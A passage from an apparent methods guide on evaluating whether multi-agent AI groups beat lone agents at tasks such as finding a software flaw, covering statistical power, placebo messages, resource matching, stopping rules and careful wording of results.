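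With 40 runs per arrangement, evaluators can reliably detect only gaps of about 30 points or more. Testing many models or settings raises that minimum. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) corrected for 216 comparisons, and 40 runs per arrangement gave it less than 80% power to detect any effect below 40 points in a single setting.

A gap can also be statistically significant and then disappear when the comparison is repeated. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared ways for customer-service agents to read warnings about earlier failures. On the first trial there were no warnings to read, so the method should have made no difference, but one method beat another by 18 points over 100 tasks. That gap was significant even after a correction for three comparisons. When they repeated the same tasks, that method was 3 points behind. An evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison behind the 25-point gap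 before relying on it.

### What to test first and when to stop

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule that makes it sensible to start with cheap tests. A baseline that does as well as the group while using no more of the chosen resource is enough to rule out an advantage over the best arrangement without contact. To show that the group did better than a baseline, the evaluator has to give the baseline at least as much of that resource as the group used. An evaluator can therefore work in this order:

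1. Read the logs. Check that the discovery is real, and see what the successful agent had received from others. Also check that the group was working properly. Yang and Shi set such checks before their experiment, for example that token limits should cut off no more than 5% of model calls.
2. Run lone agents with one share of the budget. If they succeed about as often as the group, the group wasn't necessary, and the evaluator can stop.
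3. Apply the pooling formula. If even the low end of its range is above the group's success rate, the case for contact is already weak.
4. Run the same number of agents without contact, with the same total budget. Record each agent's result separately, since 40 runs of eight agents also provide 320 lone attempts.
5. Run one agent with the whole budget, and let it clear its context and start again.
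6. If contact helped, replace the messages with irrelevant ones of similar length.
7. If the members differ, remove them one at a time or test smaller groups. Calculate Shapley values only if somebody has to divide credit.

If the third step covers many tasks, the evaluator has to apply the formula to each task separately, as with any pass@k estimate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested a coding agent that solved 34.4% of 500 tasks in one attempt and 52.9% in five. Putting the 34.4% average into the formula would predict 88% for five attempts.

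The placebo in the sixth step can weaken what looks like strong evidence for contact. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B a choice between four options. The facts that every agent saw favoured a wrong option, while facts divided among the agents favoured the right one. The agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time when they debated, compared with 1% for a vote among 30 separate answers that used a similar number of tokens. When the agents got messages about other questions instead, they chose correctly 24.8% of the time, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. The debate therefore probably helped by distracting agents from the wrong option rather than by combining their facts. The placebo used 48% more tokens, so the comparison isn't exact.

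Before starting, the evaluator should decide the smallest benefit from contact that would matter and the maximum number of runs. In the invented evaluation, if contact adds nothing, the evaluator would need about 385 runs per arrangement for an 80% chance of ruling out a benefit of 10 points, or about 100 for a benefit of 20 points. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) describes rules for stopping when a difference is clear, when it is too small to matter, or when further runs are unlikely to find a useful difference. If the evaluator reaches the maximum first, the question remains open.

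Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one produces too many false alarms. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. The correction that Arviv and colleagues use would require a gap of about 2.4 standard errors at each check, so the 25-point gap would fall just short.

Evaluators should test a lone agent for longer if it almost never succeeds. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a method that stops testing once the interval around the success rate is narrow enough. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the method treats the interval as five times wider than it is, which gives rare successes more time to appear.

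### Choices on which evaluators can differ

Evaluators can disagree about how much effort to put into improving the single agent. Nobody can try every prompt and tool, so a better single agent might always overturn a claim that the group was necessary. A reasonable limit is to put as much effort into the single agent as the developers put into the group. An evaluator assessing attackers should probably do more, because attackers will keep improving their agents, and a weak single agent makes restrictions on contact between agents look more useful than they are.

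The evaluator should tune both arrangements on tasks that are not in the final test. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search through 20 team designs, none of which helped. Ignoring the search led to a false claim of a gain 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a nested procedure that accounted for it.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to let the remaining agents reorganise after removing one. As with difference rewards, the choice depends on whether the question is about one past run or about what a smaller group would do. If the two methods give very different results, the evaluator should report both.

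A similar choice arises when the evaluator cuts off communication. Agents that expect a message board may waste time looking for it, so the evaluator should tell them they are working alone. The evaluator could also assign each agent a part of the program, as an attacker easily could, though some evaluators would object that the assignment does part of the group's work.

Whether to match tokens or time depends on which is scarce. Suppose one share of the budget in the invented evaluation takes six hours to use, and the software company will fix the flaw in a day. A single agent could make only four attempts in that time, for a 34% chance of success by the formula, while eight separate agents would have a 57% chance. Matching time therefore lowers the single agent's chance of success, but it doesn't make contact look more useful, since the separate agents finish as quickly as the group.

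An evaluator comparing a group with agents that have no contact may need to match the number of tokens each side uses, because reading messages uses tokens. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, a three-round debate among five agents used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers. An evaluator who compared that debate with only five separate answers couldn't tell whether any improvement came from the messages or from the extra tokens.

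### How to report the result

A report should give the number of successes, the resource that the evaluator matched, and an interval for the difference. For the invented evaluation, it could read:

Eight copies of the model with a shared message board found the flaw in 24 of 40 runs. Eight copies with the same tools and token budget but no contact found it in 22 of 40. The difference was 5 percentage points (95% interval −17 to +27), so contact had no detectable benefit at this sample size. One copy with one share of the budget found the flaw in 4 of 40 runs, so separate attempts greatly improved the chance of success.

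The phrase "at this sample size" matters because a small test can easily miss a real benefit. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy qualify their result similarly, reporting no detectable effect at the available power, because only 8 to 17 pairs of results in each comparison were informative.

| Evidence | Wording that it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The group beat one agent with one share | "The group did better than one short attempt" | "Working together helped" |
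| The group beat one agent with the whole budget | "The group did better than this single agent at equal cost" | "The agents had to communicate" |
| The group clearly beat the same agents without contact | "Contact raised the success rate on this task" | "One agent could never have found it" |
| The group and the separate agents did about equally well, with a wide interval | "The test detected no benefit from contact" | "Contact made no difference" |
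| The group succeeded once and nobody reran it | "The group found it, and a lone agent's chance is unknown" | "Only a group could have found it" |

The report should also list any resource that the evaluator didn't measure. If it gives the number of tokens used but not the time taken, for example, readers can't tell whether one agent could have found the flaw before the company fixed it.
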